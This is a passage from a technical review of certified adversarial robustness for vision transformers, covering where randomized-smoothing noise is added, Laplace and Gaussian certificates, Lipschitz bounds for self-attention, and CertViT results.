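On ImageNet, PixelDP with r = 0.1 lowered the accuracy of the convolutional network Inception-v3 from 77.5% to 68.3% and certified 59% of images at a radius of 0.09. Its certificates at larger radii are weak. For CIFAR-10, *SPLITZ* (Zhong and Tandon, 2024) lists PixelDP's certified accuracy as 22% at a radius of 0.25 and 2% at 0.5, compared with 61% and 43% for the pixel noise of Cohen and colleagues.

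### Where the noise can go in a ViT

Yan and colleagues applied PixelDP to ViT-Tiny, a small ViT with tokens of length 192, on 32×32 images cut into 4×4 patches. They added the noise right after the patch embedding E and rescaled E after every training step. For l2 attackers and Gaussian noise, they held the spectral norm of E at 1, so a radius proved for the tokens also holds for the pixels.

They also tried adding the noise after the first attention block, on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house-number digits. Accuracy stayed close to that of a network without noise at every noise level, for both Gaussian and Laplace noise. This is a bad sign because nothing limited the size of the block's output, so training could make the output large enough that the noise had little effect. There was also no bound on how far a pixel perturbation could move that output, so there is no certificate at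 any radius.

Noise at this position may still help against particular attacks. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) describes an experiment with noise injected after the first block of a ViT on CIFAR-10. Only the later layers were retrained, so the earlier ones could not adapt to drown out the noise. The network may have become more robust to PGD attacks, but these results are empirical and prove nothing about other perturbations.

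### Why Laplace noise failed

With κ = 1 and β = 0.05, Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 2.54r and Laplace noise only 1.41r. Yet the ViT learned with the Gaussian noise and almost completely failed to learn with the Laplace noise. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with one draw of noise per image, which is not certified accuracy.

| Network | Noise | Limit on the layer before the noise | r = 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
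|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | Gaussian | Spectral norm | 84.8% | 70.2% | 43.0% | 21.6% |
| ViT-Tiny | Laplace | Inherited l1 bound | 28.9% | 18.5% | 11.7% | 10.4% |
| ViT-Tiny | Laplace | Spectral norm | 85.5% | 80.3% | 54.7% | 31.3% |
| ResNet-50 | Laplace | Inherited l1 bound | 85.3% | 79.2% | 65.3% | 49.4% |

The cause was the l1 bound, which the ViT took from PixelDP's treatment of convolutions. In an ordinary convolution, a filter slides over the image, so each pixel value is multiplied by many of the filter's weights. PixelDP therefore adds up the absolute values of all weights for a colour channel, over every filter and every position in the window, and scales the layer so that the largest such sum is 1. In ViT-Tiny's patch embedding, each sum covers 192 × 16 = 3,072 weights. But the patches do not overlap, so each pixel value occupies only one of the 16 positions and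 is multiplied by only 192 weights. The bound is therefore valid but much looser than necessary.

If every initial entry of E is Gaussian with standard deviation τ, the sum of 3,072 absolute values is about 3,072 × 0.80τ ≈ 2,450τ, while the spectral norm of the 48×192 matrix is about (√48 + √192)τ ≈ 20.8τ. Dividing E by the sum instead of the spectral norm therefore makes the image's contribution to the tokens about 118 times smaller. Yan and colleagues measured a factor of 123 on the actual initial weights, and 38 for the first layer of the ResNet-50, which trained without trouble.

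The 123-fold reduction applies to the start of training. Yan and colleagues followed one run for 400 epochs, and the ratio between the two norms fell from 137 to 54 within 20 epochs and then stayed near 55. They also estimate that, at r = 0.03, the signal was about 4% of the noise under the inherited bound and 2.4 times the noise under the spectral limit. These estimates differ by a factor of only 60, perhaps because the second is based on the stronger Gaussian noise.

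The best evidence for this explanation is a control in which only the limit on E changed. With Laplace noise at r = 0.03 and the same training recipe, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 28.87% with the inherited bound, 70.83% with the exact l1 norm for patches that do not overlap, and 85.50% with the spectral limit. Each result comes from a single training run, but gaps of 42 and 15 points are unlikely to be due to chance. Accuracy at r = 0.03 also recovered on CIFAR-100, from 7.5% to 59.9%, and on SVHN, from 19.6% to 96.4%.

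Even with the spectral limit, the network with Laplace noise still did no better on SVHN at r = 1 than guessing the most common digit. The Laplace noise was weaker than the Gaussian noise at every r, so the table does not show that Laplace noise is better.

### A certificate for Laplace noise

The repaired networks could classify, but the proof of their robustness no longer applied. The usual Laplace guarantee requires a limit on the l1 norm of the change in the tokens, while the spectral norm limits the l2 norm. For a vector with d entries, the l1 norm can be up to √d times the l2 norm. The token sequence has 64 × 192 = 12,288 entries, so the standard conversion would require about 111 times as much noise.

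A different analysis avoids this factor. Suppose a perturbation shifts the tokens by a vector v with ‖v‖₂ ≤ s, and let z be the Laplace noise. The privacy loss is the logarithm of how much more likely the noisy output is under the original image than under the perturbed one:

privacy loss = (1/b) · Σᵢ (|zᵢ − vᵢ| − |zᵢ|).

1. The i-th term of the sum is at most |vᵢ|. If every term took its largest value at once, the loss would be ‖v‖₁/b, the figure in the usual guarantee.
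2. The noise values are independent, so this is extremely unlikely when many entries change. Some terms are positive and others negative, and they largely cancel.
3. The average loss is at most s²/(2b²).
4. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for sums of independent terms, limits deviations from the average. It depends on the sum of the vᵢ², and so on s rather than on d.

The loss therefore exceeds

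κ = s²/(2b²) + (s/b) · √(2 ln(1/β))

with probability at most β, which is enough to make the noisy tokens (κ, β)-private. Andersson, Pagh and colleagues (2024), in *Count on Your Elders*, had already published the same expression for private statistics, and Yan and colleagues present their result as an application of it. The earlier theorem, as stated, requires b to exceed the l1 sensitivity, which would again force very large noise in a ViT. The direct proof by Yan and colleagues has no such condition.

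To reach κ = 1 with β = 0.05, b must be 2.64r. The standard deviation is then 3.73r, which is 1.47 times that of Gaussian noise with the same guarantee, so Gaussian noise remains more efficient against l2 attackers. The theorem's practical use is to certify networks already trained with Laplace noise and the spectral limit, without retraining them.

With 300 noisy runs per image, the repaired networks at r = 0.1 had the following certified accuracies:

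| Dataset | Radius 0 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.2% | 69.1% | 64.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.0% | 48.2% | 46.6% |
| SVHN | 95.0% | 92.5% | 91.6% |

These radii are small. A perturbation of norm 0.03 can change a single colour value by at most 7.7 grey levels, and the smallest commonly used radius, 36/255, is nearly five times as large.

### The comparison with pixel noise

Yan and colleagues trained a second ViT-Tiny on CIFAR-10 with the same training budget, adding Gaussian noise to the pixels. The noise reduced both networks' accuracy by about the same amount, but the pixel-noise network had much higher certified accuracy.

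| Noise | Accuracy under noise | Certified at 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, on the pixels | 81.57% | 77.63% | 77.01% | 75.75% |
| Laplace, after the patch embedding | 81.14% | 69.27% | 64.41% | 51.65% |

The comparison changes the position of the noise, its distribution and the method of proof, so it does not measure the effect of position alone. A small part of the gap comes from using only 300 runs per image. With 1,000 runs, the Laplace network's certified accuracy at 0.05 rose from 51.65% to 56.30%.

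The method of proof probably matters more. Take Gaussian noise with σ = 0.254, the amount for r = 0.1, and suppose one rival class receives all the votes that the winner does not. Ignoring sampling error, the winner then needs these vote shares:

| Radius | Privacy inequality | Cohen and colleagues' theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.05 | 76.7% | 57.8% |
| 0.10 | 90.3% | 65.3% |
| 0.15 | 96.6% | 72.3% |

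The stronger theorem also applies when the noise is added after the pixel layer. Zeng, Su and Huang (2021), in *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders*, point out that if the layers before the noise have Lipschitz constant L, dividing the usual Gaussian radius at the noisy layer by L gives a certified radius for the input image. A patch embedding with spectral norm 1 leaves the radius unchanged. The Gaussian networks of Yan and colleagues could therefore receive larger certificates from the same votes.

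The bound is loose because it relies on an older form of differential privacy, which describes the overlap of two noise distributions by a single pair (κ, β). A newer form uses a whole curve of such pairs. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) derives exactly the radius of Cohen and colleagues from this newer form. Yan and colleagues also use the newer form to set some of their noise levels, but they lose its advantage by converting the curve to a single pair before they certify.

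### Adding adversarial training

The certification inequality holds however a network was trained, so better training can raise certified accuracy without a new proof. Yan and colleagues trained ViT-Tiny with Gaussian noise after the patch embedding at r = 0.1 and, at every step, searched for perturbations of norm up to 0.5 that misled the noisy network. They trained a control network with the same settings but without these attacks. The last row shows a network trained with noise but no attacks for longer, 400 epochs, and also on blends of images.

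| Training on CIFAR-10 | Radius 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only, matched control | 64.65% | 45.04% | 32.67% |
| Noise and attacks | 66.62% | 53.34% | 43.37% |
| Noise only, longer schedule | 74.30% | 57.66% | 45.27% |

At a radius of 0.10, the attacks added 10.7 points to certified accuracy under equal conditions. The longer schedule without attacks gave even higher certified accuracy at every radius in the table. Yan and colleagues did not combine the two, so it is unclear how much attacks would add to a well-trained network.

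On SVHN, training with noise and attacks from the start produced a network that returned the same class for every image. Yan and colleagues avoided this by training with noise alone for 300 epochs, then with both noise and attacks for another 150. Certified accuracy at 0.10 was then 51.3%, compared with 46.3% after 150 more epochs of noise alone.

Neither the matched control nor the network trained with attacks had any certified images at a radius of 0.20 on CIFAR-10. At that radius κ is 2, and even 300 unanimous votes leave too much sampling error to satisfy the inequality. At 0.30 the term (1 + e^κ)β exceeds 1, so no number of votes would be enough. For CIFAR-100 and SVHN, Yan and colleagues report certificates at up to 0.15, where κ is 1.5 and the proof of the Gaussian formula no longer applies. The exact formula for Gaussian noise supports these certificates, because it allows β to be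 as low as 0.002 at that radius.

Attacks suggest that the network is more robust than its certificates guarantee. The CIFAR-10 network trained with noise and attacks kept 41.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at a radius of 0.5, close to its certified accuracy at a radius of 0.1. A stronger attack might lower the 41.5% figure.

### The ImageNet runs

In their ImageNet experiments, Yan and colleagues added noise after the first convolution of an autoencoder, not after a ViT's patch embedding. The autoencoder, a small network trained to reproduce its input, sits in front of the classifier, following a design by Lecuyer and colleagues. They trained the autoencoder, froze it, and fine-tuned a pretrained classifier on its output. The figures are test accuracies under noise, not certified accuracies.

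| Classifier | Noise | No noise | r = 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | Gaussian | 81.1% | 79.3% | 77.0% | 71.7% | 51.8% |
| Inception-v3 | Gaussian | 77.8% | 76.1% | 73.7% | 68.4% | 50.9% |
| ViT-Base | Laplace, inherited l1 bound | 81.1% | 60.5% | 35.9% | 11.7% | 1.9% |

With Gaussian noise, the two classifiers lost similar amounts of accuracy, for example 4.2 and 4.1 points at r = 0.1. The privacy guarantee applies to the autoencoder, so a user can replace the classifier behind it without a new sensitivity analysis. The runs are evidence that this arrangement works with a large ViT, but they don't show how well adding noise to its tokens would work. The only certified results for noise on the tokens come from ViT-Tiny on 32×32 images.

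### What placement inside the network offers

Moving Gaussian noise from the pixels to the patch tokens cannot by itself enlarge the certificate against l2 attackers. Pixel noise with standard deviation σ reaches the tokens with covariance σ²EᵀE, so its variance is at most σ² in every direction if the spectral norm of E is 1. Token noise with variance σ² in every direction is therefore equivalent to pixel noise with the same σ plus some extra noise on the tokens. Cohen and colleagues' theorem allows the base classifier to be randomized, so it certifies the same radius when the extra noise is treated as part of the classifier. The extra noise can only make the classifier's task harder.

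A nonlinear first stage can do better because its sensitivity may vary between images. Zhong and Tandon added Gaussian noise after the first convolution and a ReLU with an upper limit. They computed a local Lipschitz constant around each image, excluding units the perturbation cannot change, and trained the network to keep this constant small. The certified radius is the maximum over γ of min(R/L_γ, γ), where R is the Gaussian radius at the noisy layer and L_γ is the local constant within distance γ of the image. On CIFAR-10, their 110-layer residual network reached 43.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 1, compared with 22.0% for plain training with pixel noise. Adversarial training with pixel noise reached 38.3%, so much of that gap can be closed by better training without moving the noise.

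Privacy also makes it possible to combine several noisy looks at one image. Lyu and colleagues showed that k Gaussian steps with noise levels σ₁, …, σ_k give the same radius as a single step with

σ = 1/√(1/σ₁² + … + 1/σ_k²),

even if each step depends on the results of earlier ones. They used a first look to decide which parts of the image to keep in the second. This improved certified accuracy against l-infinity attackers, but they note that the reduction in noise from this masking does not carry over to l2 attackers.

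The clearest practical gain is speed, because layers before the noise run once per image and only the layers after it run thousands of times. Zeng and colleagues moved the noise halfway into an 18-layer residual network whose early layers preserve distances. At σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10, the time per certificate fell from 11.2 to 7.9 seconds, and the average certified radius fell from 0.472 to 0.444. Moving the noise deeper reduced the time to 6.1 seconds and the radius to 0.387. On ImageNet, a 34-layer network took 48 seconds instead of 100, and its average radius fell from 0.654 to 0.532.

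A ViT with noise after the patch embedding saves almost no time this way, because all of its Transformer blocks still run on every noisy copy. Saving substantial time would require adding the noise after several blocks, and each of those blocks would need a known Lipschitz constant.

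## Lipschitz certificates and the difficulty with self-attention

A network with a known Lipschitz constant can be certified without noise or voting, because its certified radius follows directly from the margin. This is difficult for an ordinary ViT because self-attention has no such constant.

### From the margin to a radius

Suppose the vector of class scores F has Lipschitz constant L in l2, so that ‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L‖δ‖₂ for every x and δ. Let c be the class with the highest score at x and j any other class.

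1. The lead F_c − F_j is the inner product of F with a vector that has 1 in position c, −1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. This vector has length √2.
2. An inner product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths. If the scores move by a distance m, the lead therefore changes by at most √2·m.
3. A perturbation δ moves the scores by at most L‖δ‖₂, so it changes the lead by at most √2·L‖δ‖₂.
4. The margin is the smallest lead over any rival. The label therefore stays the same as long as

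‖δ‖₂ < margin / (√2·L).

If a model gives an image scores of 4.1 for "dog", 2.7 for "wolf" and 0.3 for "teapot", the margin between the top two classes is 1.4. With a Lipschitz constant of L = 1, the certified radius is 1.4/√2 ≈ 0.99. In the worst case, a perturbation of that size lowers "dog" by 0.7 and raises "wolf" by 0.7, which produces a tie. With L = 10, the radius falls to about 0.099, which is less than 36/255 ≈ 0.141.

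Each score can move by up to L‖δ‖₂, but the two scores cannot both move that far, because the whole score vector moves by at most L‖δ‖₂. Bounding each score separately allows for both moving that far, so it gives a smaller radius of margin/(2L), or 0.7 in the example.

A large margin alone is not evidence of robustness, because multiplying all scores by ten multiplies both the margin and L by ten and leaves the radius unchanged. The certificate also requires L to be a true upper bound, and numerical errors can make the computed L too small.

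### How the bound loosens with depth

The simplest way to bound L is to multiply the Lipschitz constants of the layers. Brau and colleagues call this bound overly pessimistic for ordinarily trained networks. The product is exact only if the direction that one layer stretches most is also the direction that the next layer stretches most, all the way through the network.

A simple example is a network of linear layers acting on two numbers, where odd layers double the first number and halve the second, and even layers do the reverse. Every layer has a spectral norm of 2, but each consecutive pair of layers returns its input unchanged. The table gives the radius certified for a margin of 1.4 when the product of the layers' spectral norms is used as L. The correct value of L would give 0.99 in every row.

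| Layers | True L | Product of layer constants | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 1 | 64 | 0.015 |
| 12 | 1 | 4,096 | 0.00024 |
| 24 | 1 | 16.8 million | 0.00000006 |

Computing L exactly is not a practical alternative, because the problem is NP-hard even for fully connected networks.

A ViT's skip connections add to the problem. If a branch φ has constant K, then x + φ(x) has a constant of at most 1 + K, a standard bound given in the survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026). ViT-B/16 has 12 blocks with two such additions each. If every branch had a constant of 1, the bound for the 24 additions would be 2²⁴, again 16.8 million. With branch constants of 0.1, it would be 1.1²⁴ ≈ 9.8. The bound covers the worst case, in which every branch's output changes in the same direction as its input, even if the trained branches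 partly cancel one another.

### Three tokens that defeat any constant

A certificate based on the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants needs a finite constant for every layer. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that the dot-product attention used in a standard ViT has no finite Lipschitz constant.

Three tokens that are single numbers are enough to see why. Let them be s, t and −t, with identity weights, so that each token is its own query, key and value. The first token attends to each token in proportion to the exponential of their product, and its output is

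f₁(s) = (s·e^(s²) + t·e^(st) − t·e^(−st)) / (e^(s²) + e^(st) + e^(−st)).

At s = 0, the numerator is 0 and the denominator is 3. The numerator's derivative in s is 1 + t² + t². By the quotient rule, the derivative of the output is therefore

(1 + 2t²)/3 = 2t²/3 + 1/3.

It equals 1 at t = 1, 67 at t = 10 and 6,667 at t = 100. Since t can be arbitrarily large, no finite constant holds for every input.

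The effect also occurs for finite changes. With t = 10, moving the first token from 0 to 0.1 raises its attention to the token at 10 from 33% to 66% and lowers its attention to the token at −10 to 9%. The output rises from 0 to 5.76, which is nearly 58 times the change in the input.

In the derivative, 1/3 is the first token's attention weight on itself, and 2t²/3 is the variance of the three tokens. Kim and colleagues show that such a variance appears for tokens of any dimension. A token at zero attends equally to all the others, however far apart they are, and a small move makes the weights unequal. The further apart the others are, the faster the weights change and the more each change affects the output. Adding bias terms to the queries and keys does not generally help, because the weights are then equal for some other token value.

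### Bounded pixels and the size of the constant

Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the tokens that enter a ViT are bounded. *On the Regularity of Attention* (Vuckovic, Baratin and Tachet des Combes, 2021) proves that dot-product attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on any bounded set of tokens, and estimates that constant. Kim and colleagues accept this but object that a finite constant can still be too large to be useful. They add that the range of tokens entering a later layer depends on the weights of earlier layers.

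Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, give an explicit bound. Let n be the number of tokens, B the largest length a token can have, and M = W_Q W_Kᵀ/√D_h the matrix that turns two tokens into an attention score. The constant of one head is at most

√3 · ‖W_V‖₂ · √(‖M‖₂² B⁴ (4n + 1) + n).

Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, derive a slightly smaller bound that is easier to read:

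√n · ‖W_V‖₂ · (1 + 2‖M‖₂B²).

For ViT-B/16, n is 197. Layer normalisation with no learned scale or shift gives every token a length of √768 ≈ 27.7, so B² = 768. If W_Q, W_K and W_V have spectral norm 1, then ‖M‖₂ is at most 1/√64 = 1/8. The first bound is then 4,671 and the second is 2,709. If the rest of the network had a Lipschitz constant of 1, a margin of 1.4 would certify a radius of 1.4/(√2 × 2,709) ≈ 0.0004, which is about a tenth of a grey level in one colour value. For twelve such layers with skip connections and one head each, the product of the layer bounds is about 10⁴¹.

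A better proof could reduce these figures but not make them small. For some weights with the same spectral norms, one can place 196 tokens at two opposite points, each at distance 27.7 from the origin, and choose the last token so that it attends to all of them equally. As in the three-token example, the derivative is then about ‖M‖₂ times the variance, or 768/8 × 196/197 ≈ 95.5. A Lipschitz constant for all bounded inputs must cover such tokens, even though real images may never produce them.

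The factor √n arises when all tokens attend mainly to one token. Moving that token by a distance m then moves every output by about m, and the output sequence as a whole by about √n·m. This factor is about 14 for 197 tokens and 24 for a 384×384 image, which has 577 tokens including the class token. An l2 attacker can benefit from this effect by putting the whole perturbation into one patch.

Castin and colleagues also prove that growth proportional to √n is unavoidable in the worst case, as long as n is not enormous. They measured the local constant, which describes sensitivity at one input, in the language models BERT and GPT-2, but not in ViTs. On real text of up to 100 tokens, it usually grew like n^(1/4), while on inputs they built to be sensitive, it grew like √n. In a pretrained GPT-2, however, growth on real text could exceed √n, apparently because longer inputs also had token vectors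 with larger norms.

Since a ViT has a fixed number of tokens, Castin and colleagues suggest dividing each attention layer's output by its bound. With the figures above, this would reduce an output of length at most 27.7 to about 0.01, so attention would contribute almost nothing. Smaller query and key weights lower the bound but also make attention less selective. For a token to place half its attention on one of 197 tokens and spread the rest equally, the attended token's score must exceed the others by ln 196 ≈ 5.3. Scores can differ by at most 2‖M‖₂B², so the second bound is then at least 14 × 6.3 ≈ 88.

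### The problem with layer normalisation

Layer normalisation partly resolves the objection about later layers. The maximum length of the tokens it returns depends only on its learned scale and shift, whatever the earlier layers do. Castin and colleagues can therefore use the same B for every image.

But dividing by the standard deviation of a token's entries can magnify a small perturbation by up to one over that standard deviation. This gain is 100 for a standard deviation of 0.01, and it grows without limit as the entries become equal. For a token with two entries, normalisation returns (1, −1) if the first is larger and (−1, 1) if the second is larger, so an arbitrarily small change can switch the result if the entries are close enough.

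In practice, implementations of layer normalisation add a small constant to the variance before taking the square root, which makes the Lipschitz constant finite. Kim and colleagues give a bound for it. However, the gain can still reach 1,000 when the added constant is 10⁻⁶. A certificate has to include this gain as well as the Lipschitz constant of the attention layer that follows.

A bound for one image can be much tighter. Suppose a token's entries have a standard deviation of 0.1, the patch embedding has spectral norm 1, and ε is 0.5. The perturbation can lower the standard deviation by at most 0.5/√768 ≈ 0.018, so the gain of the first normalisation stays below 1/0.082 ≈ 12.2. This argument weakens in later layers, where the perturbation may be much larger.

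LipsFormer, a Transformer that Qi and colleagues designed in 2023 to have a finite Lipschitz constant, avoids the division and only subtracts the mean of each token's entries. This subtraction never increases the distance between two tokens, but it does not limit B, so such a network needs a form of attention with a finite constant for tokens of any length.

### Attention based on distance

Kim and colleagues replace the product of query and key with the squared distance between them. They also use one matrix W_Q for both, which they call tying the weights. For tokens z₁, …, z_n, the weight of token j in the output for token i is

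A_ij = exp(−‖z_iW_Q − z_jW_Q‖₂² / √D_h) / (the sum of the same expression over all j).

Each head then returns Σⱼ A_ij z_j · (W_Q W_Qᵀ/√D_h) · W_V. The proof needs the extra matrix in the middle.

With tied weights, a token is at distance zero from itself, so no other token can have a larger share of its attention. Distant tokens receive exponentially little weight and cannot take part in a tie. In the three-token example, the derivative becomes

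(1 + 4t²e^(−t²)) / (1 + 2e^(−t²)),

which never exceeds 1.65.

| t | Dot-product attention | Distance attention, tied weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 67 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 6,667 | 1.00 |

If the query and key weights are not tied, a token's own key can also be far from its query. Kim and colleagues show that one can then place tokens at equal, very large distances from the query, which makes the derivative unbounded again.

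For H heads with tied weights, joined by an output matrix W_O, they prove that the l2 constant is at most

√(n/D_h) · (4w + 1) · √(Σ_h ‖W_Q,h‖₂² ‖W_V,h‖₂²) · ‖W_O‖₂,

where w solves w·e^(w+1) = n − 1. The bound depends on the number of tokens and the weights, but not on the size of the tokens. It grows slightly faster than √n, because w increases roughly like the logarithm of n.

For 197 tokens, w is about 3.14. With D_h = 64 and all spectral norms equal to 1, the bound for one head is 23.8, compared with 2,709 for dot-product attention. Part of the reduction comes from the extra matrix, which makes the output at least eight times smaller here. At the same output scale, the bound is about 190, which is a fairer figure to compare with 2,709.

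For twelve heads, the bound is 82. Multiplying the bounds of twelve such layers with skip connections would still give about 10²³, so a network designed for certification has to limit each layer's Lipschitz constant further.

Kim and colleagues tested how much such limits hurt performance on a character-level language task, using a fixed learning rate. With two layers, the test loss (lower is better) was 1.061 for dot-product attention, 1.168 for tied distance attention, and 1.246 for distance attention divided by its bound. With more layers, the gap nearly closed, and the best losses were 1.017, 1.008 and 1.029, respectively. Dot-product attention failed to train with more than ten layers. These results suggest that depth can make up for much of the lost flexibility. But the division used the bound for the l-infinity norm, which is tighter than the l2 bound, so an l2 version would probably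 perform worse.

### Cosine attention

LipsFormer keeps the product of query and key but limits the size of both. It divides every query, key and value vector by its length, with a small constant ω to avoid division by zero:

q̂ = q/√(‖q‖₂² + ω), and likewise for k̂ and v̂.

The output for token i is then

ν · Σⱼ softmaxⱼ(τ · q̂_i · k̂_j) v̂_j.

The product q̂_i · k̂_j is close to the cosine of the angle between query and key, hence the name scaled cosine similarity attention. τ sets how sharply attention can concentrate, and ν sets the scale of the output. The values must be normalized like the queries and keys, because otherwise a small shift of attention between two very large values could change the output by any amount.

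In *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, Nair (2025) improves the l2 bound for this layer to

(ν/√ω) · (n²τ‖W_K‖₂ + nτ‖W_Q‖₂ + 2n‖W_V‖₂).

The bound depends on the weights, the number of tokens, τ, ν and ω, but not on the size of the tokens. For a ViT with n = 197, ω = 10⁻⁶ and the other quantities equal to 1, it is 39 million. The factor 1/√ω multiplies the bound by 1,000. It arises because normalising a very short vector magnifies changes to it, just as layer normalisation magnifies changes to a token of low variance. A larger ω reduces the bound but leaves short vectors far from unit length.

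The factor n² is probably much too pessimistic, because the normalised vectors have length at most 1 and attention on bounded tokens needs only a factor of √n. Even so, a finite constant of this kind is mainly useful for keeping training stable, which Brau and colleagues consider the better use of Lipschitz Transformers at present.

### A tighter constant for softmax

Many earlier analyses assumed that the softmax function has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Nair proves that the constant is 1/2 for every lp norm. Yudin and colleagues also prove the upper bound of 1/2 for l2.

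1. If softmax returns the weights a₁, …, a_n, its derivative is a symmetric matrix with a_i(1 − a_i) on the diagonal and −a_i a_j elsewhere.
2. The absolute values in row i add up to a_i(1 − a_i) + a_i(1 − a_i) = 2a_i(1 − a_i).
3. This sum is largest at a_i = 1/2, where it equals 1/2.
4. The spectral norm of a symmetric matrix cannot exceed its largest row sum, so it is at most 1/2.

Softmax's Lipschitz constant cannot be lower than 1/2, because its local Lipschitz constant comes arbitrarily close to 1/2 when two entries share almost all the weight equally. Nair points out that a 2022 paper by Xu and colleagues on certified Transformers gave the constant as 1/4. A certificate based on 1/4 could give too large a radius and therefore be false.

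Nair tested the result on real networks by recording the attention scores of ViT-Base, ViT-Large and ViT-Huge on 100 images each from CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. In every layer and head, small random changes to the scores changed the softmax output by at most half as much. Language models came closest to this limit, with a ratio of 0.4999 for GPT-2.

Halving the softmax constant in all twelve layers of a ViT reduces a product bound by a factor of at most 2¹² = 4,096, which matters little for a bound near 10⁴¹. The attention scores are products of tokens, and the halved constant does not limit how fast those products change.

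### A bound that depends on where attention goes

Yudin and colleagues bound the sensitivity of attention at one particular input. Let Z be the table of tokens, A the table of attention weights and S(A_i) the derivative of softmax for row i. The local constant of one head is at most

‖W_V‖₂ · (‖A‖₂ + 2‖Z‖₂² ‖M‖₂ · maxᵢ ‖S(A_i)‖₂).

They also bound the last factor using only the two largest weights in the row, a₍₁₎ and a₍₂₎:

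‖S(A_i)‖₂ ≤ a₍₁₎ · (1 − a₍₁₎ + a₍₂₎).

If a token divides its attention equally among 197 tokens, this expression is 0.005. If it gives 99% to one token and 1% to another, the expression is 0.02. If it splits its attention equally between two tokens, the expression is 0.5, so this is the case in which attention is most sensitive.

The three-token example (0, 10 and −10) shows how much this information helps. The survey by Luo and colleagues also lists a bound by Hu and colleagues (2024), which grows with n².

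| Bound | Value |
|---|---|
| True sensitivity at these tokens | 67 |
| Yudin and colleagues, using the attention weights | 134 |
| Yudin and colleagues, all tokens up to length 10 | 348 |
| Castin and colleagues, all tokens up to length 10 | 625 |
| Hu and colleagues | 4,800 |

Yudin and colleagues compared their bound with earlier ones on ViT-L, using 5,000 ImageNet images and 196 tokens per image. Theirs was the tightest in every layer and head. It overestimated ‖S(A_i)‖₂ by 3.5% on average, while the expression 2a₍₁₎(1 − a₍₁₎), from Nair's row sums, overestimated it by 85%.

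They then trained ViT-B with a penalty that discourages undecided attention. On CIFAR-100, the penalty lowered the trained network's sensitivity at the test images. Empirical robust accuracy against an l-infinity AutoAttack at 2/255 rose from 2.1% to 3.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.1% to 88.8%. The network still had almost no robustness to this attack, and they ran no l2 attacks.

### From one attention layer to the pixels

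Neither the softmax constant nor the local attention bound gives a certificate in pixel space. The softmax constant covers only one step inside attention, while the local bound covers a whole attention head but may not hold at a perturbed image when computed at the original one.

In the three-token example, the other tokens are at 10 and −10. A first token at 1 gives almost all its attention to the token at 10, and the derivative of its output with respect to its own value is only 0.009. At 0, the derivative is 67. A certificate based on the derivative at 1 would be false for any perturbation that can bring the token near 0.

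A sound certificate would have to follow the perturbation through the network:

1. Choose a pixel radius ε. The tokens then lie within ‖E‖₂ε of their original values.
2. Find the largest sensitivity of the first layer anywhere in that ball, including layer normalisation and the skip connection.
3. Multiply the ball's radius by this sensitivity to obtain a ball that contains every possible input to the next layer.
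4. Repeat for all remaining layers. If the last ball, in the space of class scores, has a radius below margin/√2, the prediction is stable within ε.

This is difficult because the balls grow from layer to layer. A larger ball contains more attention patterns, including ones that split attention between tokens, so the worst-case sensitivity rises and makes the next ball larger still. Yudin and colleagues measure the network's sensitivity at individual test images, with the patch embedding removed. They do not carry out the steps above or report certified radii.

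Brau and colleagues know of no Transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Designers who want both image patches and a small Lipschitz constant have therefore looked for alternatives to self-attention for moving information between patches.

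## Patch-based networks built with a known Lipschitz bound

A Lipschitz certificate at radius ε requires a margin of at least √2·L·ε. At ε = 36/255 this is about 0.2L, so a network with L = 10 needs a margin of 2, and one with L = 1,000 needs a margin of 200. Four designs published between 2023 and 2026 are meant to keep L small in networks that resemble a ViT. CertViT and LipsFormer use a form of attention, while LipShiFT and LipNeXt replace attention by moving values between neighbouring positions.

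### CertViT: shrinking the weights of a trained ViT

Gupta and Verma (2023), in *CertViT*, started from pretrained ViTs and converted them in four stages.

1. They replace dot-product attention with the distance attention of Kim and colleagues, freeze the other layers, and train the new attention until the network works again.
2. They run training images through the network and record the inputs and outputs of every layer.
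3. For each layer separately, they alternate two steps. The first moves every weight towards zero by 0.01 and sets smaller weights to zero. The second adjusts the weights so that the layer again reproduces its recorded outputs within a set tolerance.
4. They fine-tune the whole network to recover lost accuracy.

The third stage searches for the matrix with the smallest sum of absolute weights that still performs the layer's function. The spectral norm cannot exceed this sum, so the procedure lowers L indirectly. For a six-layer ViT on CIFAR-10, the bound fell from 8.2 × 10¹⁶ to 9.1. The table shows results at a radius of 36/255 and the margin each bound requires.

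| Network after conversion | Clean | Under PGD attack | Certified | Bound L | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 75.1% | 42.7% | 33.1% | 9.1 | 1.8 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 46.2% | 21.6% | 9.1% | 12.1 | 2.4 |
| ViT, Tiny ImageNet | 36.3% | 13.1% | 2.3% | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| ViT-T/16, ImageNet | 57.9% | 32.4% | 21.7% | 10.9 | 2.2 |
| ViT-S/16, ImageNet | 69.2% | 51.3% | 0% | 72.9 | 14.6 |
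| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 73.2% | 59.3% | 0% | 1,720 | 343 |

Of the 14 ImageNet models that Gupta and Verma converted, only the two smallest have any certified images. No image reached a margin of 14.6, at which the network assigns the winning class about two million times the probability of the runner-up.

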